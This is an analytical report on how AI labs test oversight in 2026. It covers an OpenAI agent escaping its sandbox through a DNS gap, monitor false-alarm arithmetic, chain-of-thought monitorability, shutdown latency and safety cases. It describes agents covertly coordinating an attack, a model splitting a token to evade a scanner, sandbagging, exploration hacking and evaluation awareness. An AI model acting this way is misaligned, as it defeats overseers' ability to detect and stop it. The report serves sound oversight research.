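The new arrangements were tested in a real incident on September 20. An agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to get out of its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and reach a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on OpenAI's disclosure, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. But *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026)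 reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the agent ran for about two and a half hours.

Detection was therefore far faster than in June, although two incidents are too few to show a trend. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The agent's escape also showed a weakness in the training, because the model's reward already penalised this kind of behaviour.

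OpenAI announced on September 25 that it had paused the training and evaluation of its latest models. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Four weeks later, on October 23, it announced that it had resumed training (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

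On September 28 the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" because of unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The delay is better evidence of a working loop than a promise to learn from mistakes, because a lab loses time and money when it stops work. In the GPT-4o case, the company went ahead with a launch despite testers' doubts.

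OpenAI then blocked the DNS route at two separate layers. It abandoned the run in which the agent had escaped and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that when OpenAI resumed training, it had barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. The ban is meant to remove the whole class of escape routes rather than close one gap.

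OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, also proposed that labs write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is safe enough, though OpenAI said it was still working towards that standard. By November the company was using its strongest models to test the containment continually. If it published how many attempts the models made and how many succeeded, outsiders could use those numbers to judge whether the correction worked, which is the last part of the loop.

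### Do small failures teach enough?

OpenAI argues that with iterative deployment, small failures now can teach a lab how to avoid large ones later. This depends on three assumptions, each partly true: the failures are noticeable, the early ones do only limited damage, and what the lab learns applies to stronger models.

Real use exposes failures that a lab's own tests miss, as it did within days of OpenAI releasing its sycophantic update. OpenAI is also right that experts have a poor record of predicting how people will use AI and what will go wrong. But users are unlikely to report a failure that they enjoy or can't see. Nobody using ChatGPT could have reported the Medicare breach, and a model that deliberately hid its mistakes might produce no complaints at all. A month without complaints could mean that the model is safe or that the loop detects few of its failures.

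Some failures also can't be undone. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but it couldn't take back the advice the sycophantic version had given. A lab that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can't recall them once people have copied them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi supports iterative deployment for current models but thinks a lab can be much bolder when it keeps control of the model and can still switch it off. Even then, a release can have effects the lab can't reverse. According to thezvi, ChatGPT set off a huge increase in spending on language models, whatever OpenAI learned from it about safety.

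OpenAI accepts part of this objection. It said in 2025 that the risks of some future models might outweigh their benefits, in which case it might test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users or release only the tools the models develop. This exception is sensible, but the argument then depends on OpenAI recognising such a model before its first serious failure.

The main disagreement is over whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, most of what a lab learns should still be useful. thezvi argues that progress has already come in several jumps, and that a future jump could make safety methods stop working just when their failure becomes more dangerous. A researcher who commented on a draft of OpenAI's 2023 plan doubted that releasing weak systems would help with problems that allow only one attempt.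 The researcher also pointed out that a lab can learn from the models it already has by studying how they work inside, without releasing them.

OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive", so the two sides differ mainly over how much will carry over and whether that is enough. A lab could gather evidence on how much carries over by using its experience with each model to predict, before training the next one, which failures will appear, how often, and which corrections will still work. Predictions that got worse with each generation would be a reason to slow down. Good predictions would be reassuring about the next small step, but they couldn't rule out a sudden jump after it.

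People disagree about what counts as iterative deployment, as the release of the language model GPT-2 shows. In 2019, OpenAI at first released only a smaller version because it feared that people would misuse the full one. In 2025, it described that decision as an example of the "outsized caution" that belonged to its older view of AGI as a sudden event. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the gradual release was already iterative, and that many safety experts had appreciated the caution given what people knew at the time.

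Brundage's argument seems stronger. Releasing a small version, watching what happens and then releasing a larger one is a feedback loop, and the absence of the feared misuse doesn't show that checking was a mistake. thezvi similarly notes that people were demanding that the full model be published immediately instead, which nobody could have reversed. The dispute matters for current models because a lab that regards waiting as outdated may start to measure its feedback loop only by how fast it releases models.

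According to thezvi, iterative deployment is worthwhile only if a lab uses it partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI allowed for this in its 2023 plan, writing that it would "significantly change" its approach if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted, but the critic of the draft found this too vague to understand. The condition for ending the September pause was similarly open-ended, since only OpenAI could decide whether it was confident. A condition that others could check might be that OpenAI's strongest model fails in all of 1,000 attempts to escape the training environment, and the monitoring system detects at least 990 of them within five minutes.

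## What do "human in the loop", "monitored" and "under control" mean in testable terms?

Labs use these phrases for safeguards that act while an AI system is running. "Human in the loop" usually means that a person approves the system's actions, "monitored" that a person or program watches them, and "under control" that someone can stop them. A safeguard can fit any of these descriptions and still offer almost no protection, so anyone relying on it needs measurements of how well it works.

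### Human in the loop

Two invented labs both keep a human in the loop for their coding agents:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a person sees before they take effect | 100% | 2%, chosen by a program |
| Typical time per action | 4 seconds | 6 minutes |
| What the person sees | The command | The command, the agent's reasoning and the files it would change |
| What the person can do | Refuse, but refusals count against a daily target | Refuse, or end the session |
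| Planted errors caught | 12% | 85% |

Lab A's reviewers stop only 12% of harmful actions, although its arrangement sounds safer because a person approves everything. Lab B's reviewers are much better at spotting harm, but they see only the actions a program sends them. If the program picked actions at random, they would stop only 0.02 × 0.85, or 1.7%, of the harmful ones. If it sent them 90% of the harmful actions, they would stop 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%. Lab B's safety therefore depends mostly on the program, which a reader would not learn from the phrase "human in the loop".

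Sometimes the agent decides what a person sees. *The Oversight Game* models an agent that either acts or asks at each step, while a person either trusts it or checks. The person can change or block an action only if the agent asks and the person checks. In one simulation, an agent had to cross a grid with patches of lava. Its simulated overseer didn't know where the agent was going and picked a random move that avoided immediate danger. The two still learned to finish the task without touching the lava, because the agent learned to ask when it came close.

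So even a weak overseer can be useful if the agent asks at the right moments. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, if an agent benefits from acting alone more often, doing so can't make the person worse off. The conditions include a penalty to the agent for asking and a particular link between its interests and the person's. Designers have to create these conditions, and the proof doesn't apply to an agent for which they don't hold.

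Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

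Article 14 is a good list of what an overseer needs, but it doesn't set a minimum time per decision or a minimum share of errors caught. Its most concrete rule is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though both could still simply accept the system's answer.

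Automation bias can be large. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for people who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, its users followed it 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

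Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. A lab that describes its reviewers as experts therefore still has to show how well they do when the AI is wrong.

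People also get used to approving requests. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. In medicine, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of computerized prescription warnings and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of them. These figures don't prove carelessness, since many of the requests were probably harmless and many of the warnings irrelevant. When bad actions are rare, even a perfect reviewer approves almost everything, so the approval rate alone can't distinguish perfect review from clicking "yes" without reading.

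A lab can test whether its reviewers catch harmful actions by slipping harmful-looking ones into the queue, intercepting any that a reviewer approves, and counting how many the reviewers caught. The planted actions have to be rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A lab that plants harmful-looking actions in half of its test cases could greatly overestimate the share its reviewers would catch on an ordinary day.

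The test takes longer when planted errors are rare, but it is still practical. If a lab plants one error per 1,000 actions and 20 reviewers each see 500 actions a day, the actions they see over ten working days will include 100 planted errors.

### Monitored

A monitor, a person or program that looks for suspicious behaviour, can cover far more actions than human approval can. But when harm is rare, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI system takes a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

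- It flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions.
- It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000.
- Of roughly 10,009 flags, 9 are real, or about 1 in 1,100.

If each flag takes two minutes to review, the lab needs about 42 people working eight-hour days. Real problems would be so rare that these reviewers would probably miss a good part of them, judging by Wolfe and colleagues' experiment. For half of the flags to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one in 111,000 harmless actions. A 90% detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate and the number of people reviewing the flags.

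A second check can make the workload manageable. Suppose another program checks all 10,009 flags and also keeps 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. People then receive about 108 flags a day, eight of them real. This calculation assumes the two programs make their mistakes independently. If both flag the same harmless actions, many more false alarms will get through.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal monitoring: probes that read a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. These tests complement each other. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only failures that somebody noticed. An audit can find new kinds of failure,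 but a random sample will usually miss a rare one.

The result also depends on what counts as a miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole session, which can reveal a pattern that no single action would. It then replayed a small set of past cases and reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that the misses were all low severity.

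In one of those misses, the model had tried, without a good reason, to get into other employees' machines. It failed, and OpenAI may be right that little harm could have followed, but another assessor might have graded this more harshly. A lab should publish its rules for grading severity. It should also publish its detection rate and the number of cases, because "considerably more" could mean an improvement from 20% to 50% or from 80% to 99%.

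A monitor can catch harmful actions only in the sessions it covers. If it detects 90% of harmful actions in those sessions but covers only 60% of sessions, it catches 54% overall, assuming harm is equally common in the rest. Harm may well be more common there, which would lower the figure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together for months, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. OpenAI was closely watching only the work it considered riskiest, so it was monitoring its agents in one sense but missed months of activity by the agents behind the attack.

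Monitoring also costs money, which gives a lab a reason to limit coverage. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported the 20% figure for the company's expanded system. If the computing power needed is proportional to the amount of work monitored, covering a quarter of the work would take only about 5% of the computing power.

A monitor's value also depends on how soon it checks actions and what happens after it flags one. It can prevent harm if it checks each action before it takes effect, but if it reads the logs the next morning, it can only report what happened. The system also needs a default for when nobody responds to an alert. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This is much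 better than letting the process continue by default, although an agent can do a lot in 30 minutes. For the long-running model, the monitor pauses the session and the user decides whether to go on. That user becomes a human in the loop, so the lab also has to measure how often users let a session continue when the problem is real.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Most monitors give each action a suspicion score and block or flag actions that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but causes more false alarms. Labs can choose the threshold by trial and error, but the right setting may change when the model or its tasks change.

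*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, adjusts the level of caution continually. It uses a conformal method, a type of statistical method that can guarantee an error rate without assuming much about the data. The user chooses a target α for the share of actions that cause harm. After each action, the system updates its level of caution λ:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

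Here ℓ is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With a target of 1%, each harmful action raises λ by 0.99η and each safe one lowers it by 0.01η. Caution therefore stays level only if there are 99 safe actions for every harmful one, which matches the 1% target.

We can see where the guarantee comes from by adding up the changes over T actions:

share of harmful actions = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (ηT)

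The last term shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided that λ can't keep rising. If enough caution always prevents harm, λ can't keep rising, because it starts to fall once caution reaches that level. Suppose λ can rise by at most 20η. The harm rate is then at most 3% (1% + 2%) after 1,000 actions and at most 1.02% after 100,000. These limits hold even if someone chooses the tasks to cause trouble.

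In the full method, several overseers score every action the agent is considering, along with a safe fallback such as doing nothing. The more an action's scores differ from the fallback's, the larger its penalty. The system multiplies the penalty by λ, subtracts the result from the agent's own score for the action, and picks the action with the highest result. When λ is high enough, it always picks the fallback. In tests on software tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was set up to misbehave. In a set of text-based games, the method greatly reduced unethical actions while keeping the agent's score high. In both sets of tests, the rates of bad outcomes closely matched the targets.

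This promise is unusually clear, and it is easy to check against records. But the system has to find out whether each action caused harm. If it misses the harm and counts the action as safe, it becomes less cautious when it should become more cautious. The fallback also has to be safe, and doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when an agent is halfway through repairing a hospital's database.

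The guarantee also applies to the average harm rate, so it suits frequent small errors better than rare disasters. With a target of one harmful action in 100,000 and the same limit of 20η, the harm rate could still be twice the target after two million actions. That would mean up to 40 harmful actions, any one of which might be a disaster.

### Is the written reasoning informative enough?

Many monitors check both a model's actions and its written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. If the reasoning leaves out whatever led to bad behaviour, even an excellent monitor may miss that behaviour. So researchers need to measure how informative the reasoning is.

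OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. This depends on both the agent and the monitor, since a stronger monitor may understand reasoning that a weaker one can't. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the monitor should find signs of it in the reasoning.
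- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. The monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can reliably check something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict this from the reasoning or actions.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases it leaves alone. A monitor that gets 90% of both right scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25. The score works well for comparing models, but it doesn't predict how many false alarms a lab will get, since that depends on how rare the bad behaviour is.

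Monitors that read a model's reasoning did much better in nearly every setting than those that read only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. It calls this tradeoff a "monitorability tax". Outsiders could ask a lab that says safety comes first how much of this tax it accepts.

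Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped. The reasoning the model wrote before replying gave the monitor more information than the reply itself, which is a good reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it did.

The results had exceptions, including very low monitorability on one test of sycophancy. Reinforcement learning didn't seem to make reasoning much less informative, but OpenAI checked only two large training runs and warned that much larger runs might. It also noted that models may recognise tests and that the results may not carry over to real use. Training can damage this safeguard, as Google found in 2026 after accidentally penalising what a model wrote in its reasoning.

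In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the test data and promised to include monitorability results in the system cards of OpenAI's future frontier reasoning models. A system card is the report on tests and risks that a lab publishes with a model. The promise applies as long as this kind of monitoring remains an important part of the company's safety strategy. OpenAI also added results to the existing cards for o3, GPT-5 thinking, GPT-5.2 thinking and GPT-5.4 thinking, so readers can compare several generations on the same tests.

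An intervention test is informative only if the intervention had an effect. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 12 of 30 attempts with the hint and in 3 of 30 without it. The hint then probably explains about 9 of the 12, and the monitor should find signs of it in those. But if a hint has no effect, it will still look effective about half the time by chance, and the monitor will then appear to miss an influence that didn't exist.

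This problem had caused a false alarm in OpenAI's own results. In a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, not because it had begun to hide its reasoning. Guan and colleagues fixed the problem by using 18 of the 30 attempts to decide whether an effect was real and the other 12 to score the monitor. If they had used the same attempts for both, lucky results would have counted twice. They now leave the score out when fewer than 10% of the problems show a real effect. A missing score in a system card can therefore mean that the model rarely misbehaved in the test, which doesn't show whether a monitor would catch it if it did.

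A model's written reasoning can be useful to a monitor without describing everything the model computes. A model doing long multiplication can leave out 2 × 2 = 4, because the monitor can work that out too. For this reason, Guan and colleagues prefer monitorability to "faithfulness", which would require the text to reflect the computation completely. Leaving out a motive is more serious. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has acknowledged that a model's reasoning isn't always an accurate picture of its motives.

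Researchers therefore also measure whether models can change what they write in their reasoning when asked. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes their limited ability to do so as reassuring. The result is reassuring for now, but a lab would have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

### Under control

The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *The Oversight Game*, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and change or stop what it does when it misbehaves. "AI control" also refers to a field of research on safeguards meant to work even if the model is untrustworthy. When a lab claims its systems are under control, it is most useful to establish who can stop them, how fast, and whether anyone has practiced stopping them.

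Who should be able to stop an AI system depends on what needs stopping. Fortune (2025) described a four-person panel at OpenAI, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, with the authority to halt the release of AI systems it finds unsafe. But a committee can't act quickly enough to stop an agent that is already breaking into a website. Someone on duty, or a program, must be able to stop that agent without waiting for permission.

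In November 2026, OpenAI gave a specific figure for how fast. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, explains how it works:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop.
2. A job has to request each further piece of output from the servers that run the model. When it makes its next request, the servers check whether it still has permission.
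3. If Control Room has stopped the job, the servers refuse.

The delay arises because the servers store permissions for a short time instead of checking them at every request. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests by default, so a fault stops the work. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services use separate shutdown methods, so the 35-second delay doesn't apply to ChatGPT.

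This is one of the most testable safety claims any lab has made, but the time it measures leaves out noticing the problem and deciding to act. The full stopping time runs from the first harmful action until the system can do no more harm. In the September escape, up to 18 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert. If Control Room had stopped the agent 35 seconds after an 18-minute delay, those seconds would have been only about 3% of the total.

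Still, in 35 seconds an agent that issues one command a second could issue 35 more, and 1,000 copies could issue 35,000. Halting a model's output also doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Article 14 of the AI Act is more demanding on this point, because its stop procedure has to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state".

The September incident also shows why rehearsing a shutdown matters. The agent was under control on paper the whole time, but the automatic shutdown failed when OpenAI needed it, and someone eventually had to stop the agent by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

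A lab can run drills by starting harmless jobs that behave suspiciously, without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long each takes to stop. It should publish the slowest time and the number of failures as well as the average. It also needs to run many drills, because even if 20 out of 20 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure, which is practical for an automatic system but difficult if staff have to be woken to respond.

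## What must a lab disclose before its method can be judged?

Test results help outsiders only if the lab publishes enough detail to interpret them. Suppose a lab reports that its monitor caught 95% of planted attacks. If it caught 19 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. The monitor may have had access to the agent's reasoning during the tests but only to its commands in everyday use. If the lab has since trained the agent to avoid setting off the monitor, the 95% may no longer apply.

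To judge a claim like this, a reader needs to know:

1. The exact claim. OpenAI lists "defense in depth" among its principles, which means stacking safeguards so that others still work if one fails. Nobody can test this until the company specifies how often all the layers may fail together.
2. The models it covers, including those the lab uses only internally. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal one without the usual safeguards, so even perfect test results for OpenAI's public models would have revealed nothing about it.
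3. The stage, meaning training, testing or use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* warns that models in development may not have finished their safety training. An error rate for the finished product therefore doesn't apply to the training run that produced it.
4. The overseer, and how it compares with the model. If a lab says only that it uses debate, readers can't tell whether its critic is better than its judge at spotting wrong answers, which seemed to decide whether debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.
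5. What the overseer sees. A scanner once stopped OpenAI's long-running model from using an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model split the token in two and joined the halves only when its program ran, so the scanner never saw the whole token. But the model explained the trick in its written reasoning, where a monitor could have read it.
6. Coverage. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for work that involved its Astra models or cybersecurity. A reader who knows only how strict those safeguards are can't estimate the risk from everything else.
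7. Whether the lab trains the model on the overseer's verdicts. If it does, the overseer may have become less accurate since the lab tested it.
8. Thresholds, and the action that follows. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". The company's leaders decide when that is, on the advice of an internal group, so readers need to know what evidence would satisfy them.
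9. Test data, sample sizes and error rates. When OpenAI replayed past cases to test its new safeguards, the model didn't always misbehave in the same way again. Readers therefore need to know how many bad actions occurred in the replays as well as how many the safeguards caught.
10. The assumed behaviour of the model. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox. The long-running model spent an hour looking for a way out and found one, so a safeguard that relied on models giving up would have stopped working.
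11. Exceptions. If staff can skip the review for urgent jobs, nobody checks the agent just when people are in a hurry and most likely to make mistakes.
12. Changes since the last report. A detection rate can rise from 80% to 90% because the monitor improved or because the lab dropped its hardest tests. Running the old tests again would show which.

Even a long report can leave out the score that would cross a threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for help with new biological weapons. In one exercise, teams used the model to write research reports, and none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold. Unless Anthropic sets that score in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the model passed a test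 or the company made a judgement after seeing the results.

The assumption that models behave normally during tests is also hard to check. Anthropic looked for signs in Mythos 5.2's internal activity that the model had treated a situation as a test and let that influence a choice. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is.

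### Training on the overseer's verdicts

The seventh item matters most, because training on the overseer's verdicts can invalidate the lab's other measurements. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 training tasks and a monitor catches 90 of them. The lab then lowers the reward whenever the monitor flags the model. The model can earn the same higher reward either by not cheating or by cheating in ways the monitor misses.

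| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the model cheats | 100 | 20 |
| Caught by the monitor | 90 | 2 |
| Missed by the monitor | 10 | 18 |

The lab's records would show a 98% fall in detected cheating. Total cheating would have fallen by 80%, but undetected cheating would have almost doubled because the monitor now catches 10% of cases instead of 90%. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once someone makes it a target. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of an earlier Mythos model, has a section on this risk to its training evidence.

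A lab can reasonably train a model on verdicts, as RLHF and debate both do, because it can't improve the model's behaviour without some signal of what is good. But once the lab has used a verdict as a reward, it needs a check that played no part in training to show that the model has improved.

The verdicts can also influence training indirectly. If engineers train ten versions of a model and release the one with the fewest flags, they may be choosing the version that is best at avoiding detection. This effect is much weaker than that of using the verdicts to reward millions of attempts, but a lab should still disclose whether verdicts affected its rewards, its selection of training data or its choice between versions.

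### Safety cases

A lab could disclose all twelve items without showing that its system is safe. A safety case combines them into an argument that the system is safe. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this coding agent will not seriously damage our customers' systems", and divides it into claims narrow enough to support with evidence. It also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the argument. For the coding agent, a monitor's detection rate could be evidence, and the possibility that the agent recognises tests would be a defeater.

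Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI researchers have adopted the term but not enough of the practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI safety cases have often been attempts to justify a system that is already built. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before a frontier training run continues partly answers this objection. But OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation safety cases, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

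### The debate example, claim by claim

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows what such an argument might look like for scalable oversight. It considers an imaginary agent, slightly better than people, that does AI research inside a lab. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The lab then resets the data centre.

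The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data. To prevent this, the lab trains the agent through debate and continues the debates and training while it is in use. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers and depends on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to debate well.
2. The best way to do well in these debates is to be correct.
3. The agent stays about as accurate while it is in use.
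4. The few errors that remain can't cause a disaster.

The first claim requires training to reach an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could score noticeably higher by arguing differently. A lab can measure whether the scores have stopped rising. But they might also stop because a model is deliberately avoiding a successful strategy, such as a good counterargument it is hiding from people, so that training won't reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

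One proposed test is to continue training just one debater. If the other's score doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. But nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out exploration hacking, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap. They believe exploration hacking is the main danger at this step, but this is "mostly a hunch", so they leave the box for its supporting evidence blank.

The second claim is harder to support because people can't check the agent's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges assess each line of argument. This procedure would take far too much computation to run. A real debate follows just one of those lines, but its outcome is evidence of what the full procedure would conclude, much as a single game of Go between strong players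 is evidence of which opening moves were best.

The comparison needs support at three points:

- Debate has to give nearly the same answers as the full procedure. This needs a proof, which Buhl and colleagues expected to get from a new form of debate. It would have to cover false arguments whose flaws neither debater can find in a realistic amount of time.
- The full procedure has to give true answers. This depends partly on people judging small steps well, and on a model simulating those people accurately. Trial debates could provide some evidence, but only on questions with known answers. People's 57.6% accuracy in Carro and colleagues' debates isn't encouraging, although they weren't experts and were judging whole debates.
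- Small changes in the probabilities fed into the procedure mustn't change its final answer. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to show this, and they leave this evidence box blank too.

The third claim is the easiest to support. The lab holds debates about all the agent's answers and actions and retrains the agent at regular intervals, so the lab mainly has to show that it has set up this process correctly and retrains often enough. But the argument works only if the agent can't do serious harm before the next round of training.

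The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would require. Suppose it requires at least 20 in one run, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them bad. An average run then contains 10 bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, about 0.3% of runs contain 20 or more, which is about one run every five months at two runs a day. If sabotage required only 10 bad actions, more than half of the runs would contain enough.

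The calculation is simple, but the lab would have to estimate how many bad actions an attack would take by imagining how it might work. A scheming agent's errors also might not be independent. The sketch covers only sabotage through research papers, so malicious code and escape from the data centre need separate arguments.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument they sketch "is not strong with current techniques". They clearly mark the gaps in it, so outsiders can ask any lab that trains its agents through debate which ones it has filled. The sketch also doesn't cover agents that could cause a disaster with a single action, which may include the most dangerous ones.

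### Two documents from autumn 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes how the company contains and monitors models from training to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, reports tests of one model. Anthropic releases it to the public as Claude Fable 5.1 and to vetted users, with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.1.

The following table applies the list to summaries of both documents. The OpenAI summary is a detailed Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Anthropic summary is the card's executive summary and introduction. "Missing" means missing from the summary. The full card is more than 200 pages long and includes, for example, a section on possible blind spots in its automated audit.

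| Detail | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Partly: the 35-second halt is precise, but "layers of protection" isn't | Partly: the risk of catastrophic harm is "low", with no figure |
| Models | Partly: frontier models as a group, including unreleased ones | Stated: one model in two configurations, usually the final version |
| Stage | Stated: research, internal use and public release | Stated: mostly tests before release, plus monitoring of internal use |
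| Overseer | Partly: classifiers, AI agents and people, with no comparison to the model | Partly: an automated audit, a monitor and outside testers, with no comparison to the model |
| What it sees | Partly: requests, actions and some reasoning | Missing for the monitor |
| Coverage | Stated: all frontier model output in research and internal use | Partly: rates per monitored output, but not the share monitored |
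| Training on verdicts | Missing | Missing |
| Thresholds and action | Partly: reaching the internet stops the job, but other thresholds are missing | Partly: named thresholds for biological risk, none for the monitor |
| Test data, sizes and error rates | Partly: times for one incident, but no detection rate | Partly: some rates, but no sample sizes or detection rate for the monitor |
| Assumed behaviour | Stated: OpenAI doesn't rely on good behaviour alone in research, but relies on it more later | Partly: the model may be harder to monitor, by an unknown amount |
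| Exceptions | Partly: staff must "as a rule" use automatic review when coding | Partly: vetted users get looser safeguards, but exceptions to monitoring are missing |
| Changes | Stated: new containment after the summer's attack on Hugging Face | Stated: comparisons with earlier models, and a risk rating raised from "very low" |

Anthropic's summary gives more results, but missing details make them hard to interpret. Anthropic's monitoring found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If Anthropic monitored 100 million outputs, that could still mean thousands of cases, not counting any that the monitor missed.

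Anthropic also reports that this model is among its best at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks undetected. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. That makes it less reassuring that the monitor found no long-term strategic deception.

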